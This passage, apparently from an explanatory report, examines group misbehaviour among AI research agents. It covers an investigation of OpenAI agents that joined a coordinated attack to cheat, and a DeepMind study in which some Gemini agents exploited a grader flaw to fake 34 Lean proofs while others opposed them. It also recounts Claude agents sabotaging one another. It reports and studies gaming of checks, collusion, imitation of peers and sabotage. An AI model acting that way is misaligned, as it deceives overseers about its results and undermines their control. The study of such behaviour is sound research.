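The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), too much for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The agents they used made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well coordinated the agents were, which matters for any claim that the group acted as a single agent.

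The other 95 per cent or so ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

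The group was also far from a random sample. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in, but OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. As Anderson notes, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The high rate of participation may therefore be due more to which agents reached the board than to the board's influence on them.

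### Cheating and opposition among 100 research agents

In Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, agents running on the same model did not stay united. The study's title and date, 3 September 2026, are as given by The Indian Express. The details below come from The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

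The researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate. They gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each agent had its own persona, and all of them could use a public board, private messages and a library of every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only the automatic grader enforced that rule.

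After about an hour, the group had solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader, and others learned of it from the library. Within another half hour, the group had used the flaw to get the remaining 34 marked as solved.

| What the agents did | Share of the group |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Opposed the cheating | 24% |
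| Never noticed it | 62% |

The opponents checked the false proofs, warned other agents, organised a boycott and sent complaints to what they took to be the organisers. One agent confirmed the flaw, reported it and left without using it. Nobody had asked the agents to police one another. Their complaints went unread until the run ended. The same behaviour appeared in further independent runs.

No single goal describes these 100 agents well. A quarter of them tried to get proofs rejected, so the group was not pursuing accepted proofs by any means. Some agents cheated, so it was not pursuing honest proofs either. Even the agents that cheated were competing with each other, because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted answer.

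At most 14 agents produced the last 34 answers by cheating, while most of the others were still working on honest proofs. Yet the final score alone, 71 out of 71, looks like the work of a group that wanted a perfect score. A composite system's output can therefore seem to serve one goal because a few components act faster than the rest.

### Copies, training and imitation

There are at least three ways to explain why so many agents acted together in July without assuming the group had a goal of its own.

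Most of the agents were copies of one model with the same kind of task. Copies facing the same difficulty will often reach the same conclusion, which is consistent with many agents already trying to cheat before they found the board. But copies don't always agree. The DeepMind agents also shared a model and a rule against cheating, and they split. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, researchers told Claude agents to convert a shared body of code into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down and often escalated to sabotage. A shared goal therefore seems to matter more than a shared model.

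Training may have taught the agents to cooperate. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in certain settings to collaborate with others. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to one another. This would help explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers and why some agreed to risky experiments. Anderson reports that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs, but it is not publicly known how much Anthropic trains its models in a similar way.

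Imitation is a third possibility. Some agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were doing it. In the DeepMind study, one of the agents that changed their minds decided that the threat of punishment was a bluff after it saw others cheat without consequences. In July, participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent of the board's active agents to over 90 per cent after one of them confirmed that a method worked. This rise could have happened because agents copied the majority or because each judged separately that the attack had become worth joining.

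These explanations can all be partly true, and Anderson adds that one could regard the whole swarm as an agent less aligned than its members. Both readings also apply to the AI organisations that proposed more harmful plans than single agents did.

In a closed test environment, researchers could distinguish between some of the possible explanations by adding agents that have already passed their own tasks. Agents that were only pooling information for their own benefit would have no reason to stay. Agents trained to defer would accept work from any coordinator, including one that asked them to undo the group's progress. If the agents stayed but refused that request, and newcomers running on a different model came to do the same, a group goal would become a more plausible explanation.
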